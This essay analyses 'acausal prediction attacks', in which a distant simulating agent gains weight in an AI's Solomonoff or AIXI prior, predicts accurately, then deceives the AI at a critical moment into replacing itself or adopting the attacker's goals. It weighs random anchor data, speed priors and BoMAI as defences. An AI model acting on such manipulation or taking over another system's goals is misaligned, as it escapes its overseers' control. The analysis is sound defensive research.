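# Unguessable data as a defence against acausal prediction attacks

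## How a distant agent could mislead an AI, and why unguessable data might help

An acausal prediction attack is a hypothetical way for an agent in one possible world to mislead a reasoner in another without any signal passing between them. The reasoner, which may be an AI, weighs many hypotheses about where its data come from. One hypothesis describes a distant world whose inhabitants have made part of it reproduce those data exactly. If the reasoner considers that hypothesis likely enough, the inhabitants gain some control over what it expects next, and therefore over what it does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the argument in 2016, and people who work on the theory of AI have disputed it since.

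The problem matters to anyone who wants to tell an AI which world, or which person in it, to care about. One way to do this is with anchor data, a bitstring that a specification uses to pick out the intended world, place or person. In "the person whose computer holds this file", the file is the anchor. QACI, the question-answer counterfactual interval, is one such proposal and uses a random file. Agents elsewhere could try to make their own world fit the description, and an obvious countermeasure is to choose an anchor that they could not guess. Whether this reduces the attacker's weight relative to the intended target's, or reduces both equally, depends on how a reasoner initially assigns weight to hypotheses.

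### The Solomonoff prior

A prior is an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, takes computer programs as its hypotheses. Fix a programming language, consider every program in it, and give a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2 to the minus ℓ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string x is then, in the form that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) uses,

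M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next bit, one divides the M of the longer string by the M of the string seen so far.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) uses the string 0101 as an example. Suppose, with invented lengths, that only two programs in the language print something that begins this way. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 14 bits long and prints 0101 and then only ones. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1. The 10-bit program prints a 0 next and the 14-bit program prints a 1, so the next bit is a 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94 percent. If the next bit is a 1, the 10-bit program is ruled out and all the weight goes to the 14-bit program.

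Short programs dominate such sums. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A row of 10,000 ones has a very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*).

The prior ignores running time, so a short program that needs billions of years to print its first bit outweighs a slightly longer one that prints it at once. Nobody can compute the prior exactly, partly because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. The prior also depends on the choice of programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi give the standard result that any two general-purpose languages agree on the complexity of every string up to a constant, but the constant can be large. Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that there is no truly universal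 prior. So all bit counts in this subject are relative to some language, and an attacker might do much better under one language than under another.

### Worlds inside short programs

A short program can pass through very complicated states on its way to a simple output. The usual illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. According to Xu, programs for it can be as short as 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction that specifies which cell to read and how often, and arrives at roughly 16 bytes, or 128 bits, for a world that gives rise to agents with preferences. The agents add nothing to the length of the program, since they evolve as it runs. The weakest figure is the 8 bytes, his admittedly inexpert guess at how large a pattern would have to be for intelligent life to evolve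 from it, and he widens the final range to between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Even 1,000 bytes is far less than the data a reasoner would take into account in an important decision, which he puts at a megabyte or more.

Xu uses an analogy to explain why a world full of strangers would be a good hypothesis about data from Earth. In a hypothetical, crippled version of Python, the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and pass it to the function that executes text as code. Programs written this way lose any safety features specific to the crippled language.

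Something similar could happen when a reasoner predicts what a certain person will type. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, the universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The whole universe may well be simpler to specify than the Earth, because its initial conditions are simpler. But the program must then pick out one keyboard in all of space and time, which takes many bits.

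Those bits belong to the bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in a world to read off the observed data. An example is "take the pixel values of this camera, on this robot, from this moment on", spelled out in terms of physics. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, puts bridge rules at the centre of the problem in AXRP's podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Camera pixels are very complicated to describe in terms of fundamental physics. An attacker in another world who simulates what the AI sees can choose a much simpler output channel, which is the place in that world from which a program reads the bits it outputs. For example, the attacker could write the result into that world's equivalent of electron spins.

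Two hypotheses compete to explain the same data. The honest hypothesis describes the intended world and the data's intended place in it. The attacker hypothesis describes another world, in which an agent with its own aims has arranged a match with the data. The attacker still has to work out the complicated bridge rule to know what the camera would show, but it does this while the program runs, and its reasoning adds nothing to the program's length. Kosoy notes that if the attacker hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, it is favoured by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor works out the same comparison for an idealised agent in *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI*.

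Kosoy also explains the saving less technically. The honest hypothesis gives no reason why the data come from this AI rather than from a clump of dust in outer space, so the program has to specify this in full. Under the attacker hypothesis, the data come from this AI because it is about to have a great deal of power and somebody wants to influence it.

### What the attacker wants

The attacker wants control over resources in worlds it cannot otherwise reach. Xu gives the deliberately contrived example of a reasoner that uses the prior to decide which program to write and run next. Agents who could tilt that decision might get themselves written into existence in the reasoner's world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in *Probable Environment Hacking* (2016) that a distant superintelligence might gain the whole future that an AI like ours would otherwise control by simulating a large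 number of such AIs, which would take few resources compared with what it gained. They also specify that the local AI does the damage itself, by modelling the distant agent and acting on what the model implies.

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy says the simulators would predict the AI's data correctly until they had gained its confidence. At a critical moment, they would make the simulation diverge from reality, so that wonderful things follow in it if the AI replaces itself with a different AI and horrible things follow if it does not. The AI's next observations would refute this prediction, but by then the AI would have replaced itself. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, mentions a variant in which the AI expects disaster if it departs from a certain policy, so it never departs from the policy and never observes anything that would refute the prediction.

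An attacker can target an AI's beliefs about the future or its goal, and the goal is the more important target for anchor data. An AI that already knew its utility function, the numerical statement of what it should pursue, might be able to ignore the simulators and act as if it were outside any simulation, because its actions would have much larger consequences there. But most designers expect an AI to learn its goal from evidence, and Kosoy argues that the attacker can then target whatever process discovers the utility function. For example, an AI might infer what people want by watching them. Under the attacker hypothesis, the figure it has been watching only looks human and really wants what the attacker wants. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI tries to do what its programmers really meant. The AI must first identify the programmers as the cause of the keystrokes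 it receives, so an attacker who supplies a more likely cause can make the AI treat that cause as its programmers.

Their main advice is to keep most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. One could try to build this in by excluding every hypothesis that involves a simulation, but doing so formally requires a definition of such hypotheses, and it is unclear how to write one. An anchor that attackers cannot match would make the definition unnecessary.

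It is far from settled that the threat is real. The blogger nostalgebraist raises probably the most awkward difficulty in *Am I Confused About the "Malign Universal Prior" Argument?* (2024). The attackers live inside programs, so they cannot compute the Solomonoff prior or simulate anybody who uses it. At best they can study computable substitutes. But people who need a substitute for practical work will pick one that favours fast programs, and a program that must simulate whole galaxies before it prints a bit is very slow. On this view, the attackers can influence only a prior that they cannot reason about well. One reply in the discussion below the essay is that rough knowledge may be enough for manipulation, just as one of ten expert advisers to a government can guess whom it will trust without simulating it.

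Cole Wyeth had earlier rejected the whole argument, but in *Changing My Mind About Christiano's Malign Prior Argument* (2025) he says he now finds no obvious logical flaw in it. He also lists many conditions that an attack would have to meet. The attacker's world must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about influencing other mathematically possible worlds. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Kosoy is more worried. In a review below Xu's essay, she argues that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any reasoner that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and is clever enough to work out what distant civilisations would want. No one has proved either side right. Even if an attack is as unlikely as Wyeth thinks, a defence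 is worth examining if it takes few resources and protects an important decision.

### Data that nobody could guess

In one sense of "unguessable", data is unguessable if no short program prints it. Kolmogorov complexity measures this for a single string, as the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of π look random but have low complexity, because a short program prints them. Long sequences of coin flips rarely have a program much shorter than themselves. Grünwald and Vitányi show, by counting the available programs, that a fraction smaller than 2 to the minus k of all n-bit strings has a complexity below n − k. For 256 coin flips, the chance that any program shorter than 236 bits prints them is therefore less than one in a million.

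Entropy is a property of the source. It is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome drawn from a known distribution. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. The entropy of a computable source is roughly the expected complexity of its output. But an average can hide an outcome that is easy to guess, so cryptographers prefer a stricter measure called min-entropy. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely outcome, which for the biased coin is only 0.15 bits. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its glossary entry *Min-Entropy* as a worst-case measure of unpredictability.

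Entropy and min-entropy can differ widely. A file that is a famous poem with probability one half and 256 fresh coin flips otherwise has about 129 bits of entropy, but only 1 bit of min-entropy, because an attacker who guesses the poem is right half the time. For a string of fair and independent coin flips, both measures equal the length of the string. NIST calls this "full entropy" and in practice allows a shortfall of at most one part in 2^32 per bit.

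The intuition behind the defence is that an agent cannot match data it cannot guess. A program is ruled out if it prints a wrong bit. If the data include 256 coin flips, an attacker who has to guess them succeeds with probability 2^-256, or roughly 1 in 10^77.

At the end of his essay, Xu considers a related defence, in which the designers hide the choice of prior by making the programming language that defines it depend on very precise historical data. Attackers would have to simulate that history to learn which language the reasoner uses, and they could no longer concentrate on reasoners whose language favours them. Xu says this defence assumes that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe, and that the attacking worlds cannot coordinate with each other. The first assumption also applies to anchor data, because attackers could get the string right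 by simulating the history that produced it instead of guessing.

An attacker can match the anchor in four ways, and high min-entropy is a direct obstacle only to guessing. It can guess the anchor by writing down a likely string. It can copy the anchor after it exists, if it has any access to a world or a record that contains it. It can simulate the world that produces the anchor and read off the string, if it knows that world's laws and starting conditions and, if chance plays a part, how the chance events turned out. Or it can produce every possible string of the right length, which guarantees a match but requires a great deal of space.

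### Keeping the accounts

A single rule covers all these cases. Write L_H and L_A for the lengths in bits of the honest and the attacker hypothesis, and P_H and P_A for the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the data. (A program that prints one fixed string gives that string probability 1 and every other string probability 0. A hypothesis that involves chance spreads its probability over many strings.) Before the data arrive, the odds of attacker against honest are 2 to the power L_H − L_A. Bayes's rule multiplies these odds by P_A/P_H. In logarithms to base 2 this becomes

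log-odds of attacker against honest = (L_H − L_A) + log₂(P_A / P_H).

The first term is the difference in description length, and the second measures how much better or worse the attacker predicted the data. A positive total favours the attacker, and each bit is a factor of two in the odds.

The numbers in the running example are illustrative. The honest hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe the laws and starting conditions of our world and the bridge rule. The attacker hypothesis takes 980 bits to describe the attacker's world and its output channel. Neither figure includes the anchor. The attacker hypothesis therefore starts 20 bits ahead, which gives it odds of 1,048,576 to 1 over the honest one. This lead is small compared with Kosoy's 100 bits, but a reasoner would already treat the attacker hypothesis as practically certain.

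Ordinary evidence can reverse such a lead. Suppose 30 more bits come in, the honest hypothesis predicts them all with certainty, and the attacker's simulation is too crude to do better than chance. Then P_H is 1, P_A is 2 to the minus 30, and the log-odds fall from 20 to −10, which puts the honest hypothesis ahead by about a thousand to one.

If the designers add an anchor of 256 random bits, the description lengths stay the same, so any change has to come through the second term. An attacker who guesses blindly has a P_A of 2 to the minus 256. The honest hypothesis incurs the same penalty, because it describes a world in which somebody tossed coins and it can't predict the tosses either, so the anchor doesn't put this attacker at a relative disadvantage.

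## The prediction attack on AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It predicts with the Solomonoff prior and acts on its predictions. The agent and its environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the actions as input and print percepts. At each turn AIXI discards every program that has printed a wrong percept and compares plans by

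value of a plan = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, plan), summed over all remaining programs q.

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and R(q, plan) is the total reward the program prints up to a fixed horizon if the agent follows the plan. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan and then repeats the calculation.

AIXI is uncomputable, like the Solomonoff prior it uses, and theorists treat it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard result that a reasoner with Solomonoff's prior learns to predict any computable source accurately once it has seen enough data. Such guarantees limit the total error, but they do not prevent a single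 error at the worst possible moment. The danger may not be limited to AIXI. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument for the danger depends little on Solomonoff induction.

### From accurate prediction to control

Diffractor describes the attack from the attacker's side. The attacker lives in a world that a short program can run. It looks for two places there that are easy to describe, one to watch and one to write to. Among AIXI's hypotheses is a program that runs this world, feeds the victim's actions in at the first place and reads percepts off at the second. The attacker therefore adopts a standing policy. If what turns up at the first place looks like what the intended victim would send, it writes at the second place what that victim is about to see. This takes little effort, since the attacker can do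 other things while it keeps an eye on the input. (Whether anybody inside a world could identify such places is a separate question, which Christiano and the researcher Michael Cohen have argued over.)

Diffractor notes that an attacker who writes a 0 gives up its influence over every victim that sees a 1 at that point. So the attacker follows the plan Kosoy describes. It predicts accurately until an important decision, then predicts doom unless the victim does what it wants.

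Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1. Under the honest hypothesis, the victim's own plan earns 1 and the attacker's preferred plan earns 0. Under the attacker hypothesis, these rewards are reversed. With the attacker's 20-bit lead from the running example, the victim's own plan has an expected reward of about one millionth and the attacker's has nearly 1, so AIXI chooses the attacker's plan. If the attacker were 20 bits behind, the expected rewards would be swapped. A worse threat would not help the attacker, because AIXI's usual definition limits rewards to a fixed range and the threatened reward is already the minimum.

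The malicious strategy adds nothing to the program's length, because the inhabitants work it out while the program runs. One commenter on Diffractor's post objects that a program which predicts correctly and then turns malicious must be longer than one which just predicts correctly. Xu discusses this objection under the name "malign implies complex". It would be a good objection if somebody had to write the malice into the program.

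The timing of the deception may also help the victim. Wyeth points out that a complete hypothesis of this kind must specify when the attacker intervenes. Few moments have short descriptions, and those that do become rarer as time goes on, so a victim that lives long enough should learn that nobody is going to intervene. He does not find this very reassuring, because the learning is slow and fear of an intervention could affect the victim for many years, particularly around important decisions.

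### When the attack succeeds

Once the data have eliminated the programs that predict badly, the attacker's program and the shortest honest one remain, and their lengths decide between them. The attack succeeds if

L(attacker's world) + L(attacker's channels) < L(victim's world) + L(bridge rule),

where L is the length of a description in bits. In the running example, let the honest hypothesis use 300 of its 1,000 bits for our world and 700 for the bridge rule. Let the attacker hypothesis use 900 of its 980 bits for the attacker's world and 80 for both its channels. The attacker's world is then three times as complex as the victim's, and the attack still works because the bridge rule is so long. When the inequality goes the other way, the attacker is nearly powerless. Diffractor speaks of affecting the 100th decimal place of the victim's probabilities, which would correspond to a deficit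 of about 332 bits.

The inequality compares single programs, but the prior adds up all the programs that print the same data, so an attacker can gain weight by making copies. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose argument Wyeth quotes, imagines a civilisation with the same physics as its victim that runs a trillion simulations of the victim's planet. Each simulation has roughly the weight of the real planet, so together they far outweigh it. The gain from copying is limited. It takes about 40 bits to pick out one of a trillion places, so a trillion equally simple places together have no more weight than one place that takes no bits to describe. At best, copying saves the attacker the whole length of its channels. In the running example, that would be 80 bits, and the lead would grow from 20 bits to 100.

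### Punching down

An attacker can win only if the victim's honest hypothesis is longer than the attacker's. Diffractor describes this as attackers only being able to "punch down" in complexity. This seems to protect most victims, because short programs are scarce.

There are 2^n bitstrings of exactly n bits and fewer than 2^(n+1) of at most n bits. So even if every string of up to 980 bits were an attacker hypothesis, there would be fewer than 2^981 of them. To make the number of victims as large as possible, suppose that every string of exactly 1,000 bits is the honest hypothesis about a different victim, which gives 2^1000 victims. If each attacker hypothesis matches the data of only one victim, attackers can have a lead of 20 bits or more over fewer than one victim in 2^19, or about one in half a million. For a lead of 100 bits or more, the fraction is below one in 2^99.

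Attackers could write to many places at once, but a world has only a limited number of simple places. In any case, a world combined with a particular pair of channels is itself a program, so the count already includes every such combination.

A commenter on the post thinks this is close to fatal for the attack, and complains of "too many pigeons and not enough holes". The commenter gives the example of a string somewhere in the digits of π. A program for π is short, but specifying where a given n-bit string begins usually takes about n bits, so the simple world and the complicated bridge rule together are about as complex as the string itself. If an adversary reproduces the string at an easily described place in some other simple world, the string was simpler than it looked, which can be true of only a small minority of strings.

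On this reasoning, a designer should want the AI's data to be as complex as possible. Adding 256 coin flips to what each victim sees increases the number of possible victims from 2^1000 to 2^1256. The number of attacker hypotheses of up to 980 bits stays the same, so they can match fewer than one victim in 2^275, and a match with the designer's own AI is very unlikely. The weak point of this argument is that it keeps the limit at 980 bits, even though the coin flips also lengthen any honest program that has to print them, which lets longer attacker hypotheses compete.

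### Attackers that read the input

The count also assumed that each attacker hypothesis matches only one victim, but another commenter suggests that a single short program could attack a great many complex victims. The attacker could run something close to Solomonoff induction on what arrives on its input channel to work out which world the input comes from, then choose its output accordingly. It would have to use a computable substitute for the prior, but the commenter expects the method to work on a wide range of worlds, such as all those that a computer can simulate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem).

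nostalgebraist gives a reason to think this is harder than it sounds. Suppose the attackers simulate a world in which somebody uses a prior like Solomonoff's. That prior runs many programs, and one of them is the program that contains the attackers. The simulation therefore contains a copy of itself, along with a great many irrelevant galaxies, and it always runs more slowly than the original. By the time the attackers see somebody read their output channel in the simulation, the moment to write to it is in their own distant past. He allows that they might get around the delay by reasoning ahead instead of simulating every step.

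The proposal has a more basic flaw when used against AIXI. The input consists of AIXI's actions, and a fixed rule determines those actions from the data AIXI has seen. Suppose two victims have the same design and receive identical data for a thousand turns, after which their data differ. They send identical actions during those turns, so the attacker's program receives the same input from both and predicts the same next percept for both. That prediction is wrong for one of them, and their actions can differ only after this error.

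Reading the input does help the attacker if its victims differ in some way that the program does not have to predict. Two agents that use different programming languages to define simplicity may act differently on the same data, and the attacker could use that difference to tell which one it is facing. It could also use side information that a reasoner gives its hypotheses without asking them to predict it. So the reply partly works for a varied population of AIXI-like agents, but not for identical agents that see different things.

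An attacker can also spread its bets. In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, Christiano has the attackers pick one target at random, with a higher chance for the more important ones, and write out what that target would observe. If they divide their efforts equally among N victims with different data, the attacker hypothesis gives each victim's data a probability of 1/N, which costs log₂ N bits. (If the attacker's world is deterministic, the attackers can use N different channels instead, and the longer descriptions of the channels cost at least as much on average.) The condition for success becomes

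L(attacker's world) + L(attacker's channels) + log₂ N < L(victim's world) + L(bridge rule).

An attacker with a 20-bit lead over the honest hypothesis can divide its efforts among about a million victims before it loses that lead. With the 100-bit lead that Kosoy used as an example, it could divide them among about 10^30. The scarcity of short programs still constrains the attack, but now by limiting how many victims each attacker can target.

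### Victims worth attacking

N does not have to include every victim. Diffractor's own reply to the counting argument is that a world that runs an AIXI-like agent with a large influence on the future will attract far more attention from would-be attackers than an arbitrary complex computation.

Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a version of the prior that favours a given attacker, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing. An attacker that ignores everything else can concentrate its efforts by a factor of between 10^9 and 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits. These figures are guesses, as Xu says, but even the lower one is enough to undermine the earlier counting argument. If only one in 2^30 of the 2^1000 victims is worth attacking, 2^970 remain, and the strings of up to 980 bits outnumber them. Most short programs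 do nothing of interest, so this does not show that each remaining victim has an attacker, only that counting can no longer rule it out.

Xu doubts that competition between attackers would help the victim much, though popular targets might attract attackers with opposite aims whose efforts would cancel. Weight falls so steeply with program length that the simplest interested world may dominate the others. Even a hundred equally strong worlds could, in effect, take turns if each intervened with a probability of 1 percent and accepted about a hundredth of the gains on average.

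A designer could try to give the honest hypothesis the same advantage by building into the prior an expectation that the data belong to a reasoner whose decisions matter. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers this kind of importance weighting, which requires an accurate measure of importance. If the measure overvalues some region of space, aliens could build "zoo Earths" with access to that region, and so gain prior weight for reasoners who control nothing of value.

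### What happens to the bridge rule

Diffractor's other reply to the counting argument is Kosoy's point about the bridge rule, which is part of the right-hand side of the condition. A long bridge rule makes only the honest hypothesis longer, because the attacker can deduce the rule and so needs no extra bits for it.

One commenter asks why the bridge rule should be complicated, since in the Game of Life one could read the cell at position 0,0. That rule would work for somebody who could choose where the AI's data come from, but a camera on a robot is not at the simplest location in physics. Another commenter answers that Maxwell's equations look simple, but locating the Earth in the quantum multiverse takes more random bits than there are atoms. It is doubtful that most of those bits give the attacker an advantage, because it has to match the same random outcomes. The attacker clearly benefits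 from the part of the bridge rule that it can deduce, such as which arrangements of matter are cameras and which cameras feed a powerful AI.

AIXI is badly placed to make that deduction. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies how AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about. Wyeth connects this with the attack in his own essay. People know that anything that reasons about our universe is inside it, so they expect their data to come from somewhere a reasoner could be. Solomonoff induction does not build in this assumption, and it assigns low probability to running inside a robot. The honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify this fact, and Kosoy's attacker exploits the shorter description available to a hypothesis that doesn't need them.

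Diffractor considers whether the victim could shorten its own bridge rule by the same trick, using a hypothesis that contains a helpful agent. This agent would want to predict the victim's data accurately and would work out the bridge rule to do so. Diffractor answers that a helpful agent would probably take more bits than an attacker, because the hypothesis would have to specify a goal that is best satisfied by accurate predictions of this particular world. Attackers need no such specification, since many simple laws of physics might eventually produce agents with a motive to interfere. This is plausible, but Diffractor doesn't estimate how many bits either would take.

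Wyeth reduces the remaining disagreement to which is longer, the description of the attacker's physics or a pointer to our planet and the predictor on it. He does not know, but he doubts that the pointer can be much longer. Intelligent life arises and spreads everywhere in the attacker's world, so given that world's physics, "intelligence" should have a fairly short description, which can then be used to locate us. If he is right, the attacker's advantage from the bridge rule is much smaller than the 100 bits in Kosoy's example, and could even be negative.

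The pigeonhole objection is therefore correct for the average agent, which is complex, of little interest to attackers, and safe. But people who worry about the attack have in mind an AI that controls a large part of the future, and there may be few enough of those for attackers to consider them all. The protection for such an AI depends on the difference in description length between the attacker's hypothesis and the honest one, which no one has measured. Random data improves that protection only if it adds more bits to the attacker's hypothesis than to the honest one.

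## Adding coin flips to the data an AI predicts

In the simplest form of the defence, a designer tosses n fair coins, records the results as a string of bits and appends the string to the data a universal predictor uses to work out what comes next. The attacker then has to reproduce the flips along with everything else, and one can calculate how much of its 20-bit lead it loses as a result.

The calculation below, which does not come from the literature, applies the log-odds rule to the running example. It assumes that the predictor uses the Solomonoff prior and has no time limit. It also assumes that the coins are fair, and that nothing in the other data or in either world's laws gives any information about how they land. The attacker is assumed to have no copy of the results but to know that n coin flips come at this point in the data. The honest hypothesis implies this too, so neither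 hypothesis needs extra bits to specify where the flips are. Finally, the calculation assumes that both hypotheses have predicted all the other data equally well.

### Committing to a string or tossing coins

With 256 flips, the honest hypothesis gives any particular result a probability of 2^-256. For an attacker that commits to one string, P_A is 1 if the string is right and 0 if it is wrong. The string is almost certainly wrong, in which case the predictor discards the attacker's program for good. In the one case in 2^256 where the string is right, the attacker's lead grows from 20 bits to 276, because its program gave the result 2^256 times the probability that the honest hypothesis did.

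An attacker can hedge by spreading its probability equally over k strings. The chance that the real string is among them is k/2^256, and the lead after a match is 20 + 256 − log₂ k bits.

| Strings covered | Chance of a match | Lead after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^-256 | 276 bits |
| 2^128 | 2^-128 | 148 bits |
| 2^236 | 2^-20, about one in a million | 40 bits |
| 2^255 | 1/2 | 21 bits |
| 2^256 | 1 | 20 bits |

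In every row, the chance of a match times the odds after a match is 2^20. The attacker's average odds are therefore the same whatever it does, and it can only get a larger lead by accepting a smaller chance of a match. A lead of 20 bits already makes the reasoner practically certain of the attacker hypothesis, so a larger lead adds very little, and the attacker does best by covering every string.

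This is easy if the attacker's world has random physics. The inhabitants toss coins of their own and write the results to the output channel. They decide to do this while the program runs, so it doesn't make the program longer. The attacker hypothesis now gives the data a probability of 2^-256, just as the honest hypothesis does. The second term of the rule is log₂ 1, or zero, so the lead is still 20 bits, as it would be after a million flips. The inhabitants then continue to simulate the victim's world as if the victim's coins had landed the way theirs did. This is correct whenever the predictor has not already discarded the program.

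The attacker's coins have to be fair. If they landed heads nine times in ten, the attacker would lose about 0.74 bits per flip relative to the honest hypothesis, and its lead would be gone after about 27 flips. But a fair coin is about the simplest random process there is, so a competent attacker should be able to imitate one easily. Pure randomness removes only the attackers that commit to a small share of the possible strings.

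### The same result with deterministic programs

This calculation used hypotheses that involve chance, whereas the programs in Solomonoff's sum are deterministic and each print one fixed string. The two descriptions are equivalent. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that a sum over deterministic programs is also a weighted mixture of probabilistic hypotheses, and that every such mixture over all the hypotheses a computer can approximate from below is a Solomonoff prior for some programming language. (Strictly, the probabilities in these hypotheses may add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing.)

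The first half of the proof is short. Every program for a universal machine consists of a code that selects a simpler machine, followed by the input for that machine. One can therefore group the programs by their opening code:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of the code for machine i) × (probability that machine i prints x when its input is coin flips), summed over all machines i.

A hypothesis that involves chance is thus a family of deterministic programs that begin the same way and differ in the bits that follow. A theorem in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the matching lower bound. For any such hypothesis, M(x) is at least 2^(−K) times the probability the hypothesis gives to x, where K is the length of its shortest description.

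In the running example, the honest hypothesis takes 1,000 bits without the anchor. The deterministic program that prints the right flips is those 1,000 bits followed by the 256 flips, or 1,256 bits in total. The attacker's program also grows by 256 bits, from 980 to 1,236, so it is still 20 bits shorter.

If the attacker's world is deterministic, its inhabitants have no random coins to toss. They could instead write all 2^256 strings in different places, but the program would then have to specify which place to read. The addresses of these places would average at least 256 bits, because making some shorter would make others longer. The attacker could avoid needing so many places by having the program contain the 256 bits and feed them into the world at an easily described point, where the inhabitants would copy them to the output channel. This also takes 256 bits.

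The result also removes the apparent benefit of coin flips in the counting argument. Attacker hypotheses with a 20-bit lead can now be up to 1,236 bits long instead of 980, so they can still match at most one in 2^19 victims.

### Data that the honest hypothesis predicts better

For extra data to help the victim, the honest hypothesis must give them a higher probability than the attacker does. If the honest hypothesis has the true probabilities, the attacker's lead shrinks on average by

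Σ P_H(x) × log₂(P_H(x) / P_A(x)), summed over all possible strings x.

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two hypotheses give every string the same probability. The entropy of the data does not matter by itself, because it adds the same amount to both hypotheses' expected log loss.

A biased coin can therefore be a better anchor than a fair one. Suppose the physics in the honest hypothesis implies that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, but the attacker doesn't know this and treats the coin as fair. The honest hypothesis loses about 0.47 bits per flip and the attacker loses 1, so the attacker's lead shrinks by 0.53 bits per flip and disappears after about 38 flips. No number of fair flips would remove the lead, even though each has about twice the entropy.

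The main difficulty is finding something about our world that the honest hypothesis implies and the attacker doesn't know. Under the Solomonoff prior, the attacker can run our physics indefinitely and discover that the coin is biased. It also knows which regularities to look for, because it has already been predicting the victim's other data successfully. Limiting computation looks more promising, because an attacker might have to run for a very long time to work out the right probabilities.

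### Penalties for slow programs

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose dividing each program's usual weight by its running time:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that print x.

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x. A program that takes a million steps loses about 20 bits. A predictor with this prior provably does nearly as well as one that knows the true probabilities, if a computer can estimate those probabilities in polynomial time, as it can for fair coins.

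In the running example, the attacker would lose its 20-bit lead if its program took about a million times as long as the honest one. But it may not be that much slower. The attacker's program has to run a world until intelligent life evolves, but the honest program may have to run our universe for just as long, and the attacker can use shortcuts to predict what the victim sees. Coin flips make no difference to this either, because they add the same number of bits to both programs and take very little time to copy.

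Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, from 2002, penalizes long programs more heavily. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it uses 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)). Doubling the length penalty also doubles the attacker's lead, to 40 bits, so the attacker could be a trillion times slower before it fell behind. Filan and colleagues leave open how well this prior predicts random sequences.

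### A boxed AI with a speed penalty

The most detailed discussion of randomness and speed penalties concerns BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents it as a theoretical AI designed to have no reason to seek power. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it tries to maximise only the reward it receives in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the AI gets no more reward for that episode, so influence over the outside world should be useless to it.

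BoMAI has to learn this from experience, and a malign hypothesis could lead it to learn something else. Its hypotheses are programs that can read from a tape of fair coin flips and may take at most ℓ steps per episode, plus a fixed allowance for the whole lifetime. The prior multiplies each program's weight by β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. This penalizes slow programs much more than dividing by their running time would. With β = 0.9, each extra step per episode lowers a program's weight by about 0.15 bits, so an attacker with a 20-bit lead would lose it if it needed 132 more steps per episode than the honest hypothesis.

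AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, while BoMAI plans each episode with only the most probable one. Michael Cohen argued that this makes an attack harder. Attackers that together held a tenth or even a fiftieth of the weight might take over an AI that averages, but they could not combine their weight against BoMAI. Paul Christiano doubted that this would help much, since for most kinds of physics the most probable hypothesis may itself be an attacker's. The running example partly supports him. An attacker with a 20-bit lead completely controls BoMAI's predictions, and coin flips don't change that lead because every program can copy the flips from the tape.

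Cohen and colleagues do use randomness against another kind of bad hypothesis, a program that predicts the reward by simulating the world for a further year and then reading the value stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, this value is the reward the operator entered, so the program fits the data perfectly. But an AI that believed this hypothesis would want somebody outside to change the memory. To counter this, the operator goes from the room into an antechamber after each episode, and a random draw decides whether he must take a drug that causes amnesia before he leaves the antechamber. The program needs the result of the draw to simulate what the operator does next, but it has to start simulating before the draw. If it simulates the wrong result, it must redo some of the work.

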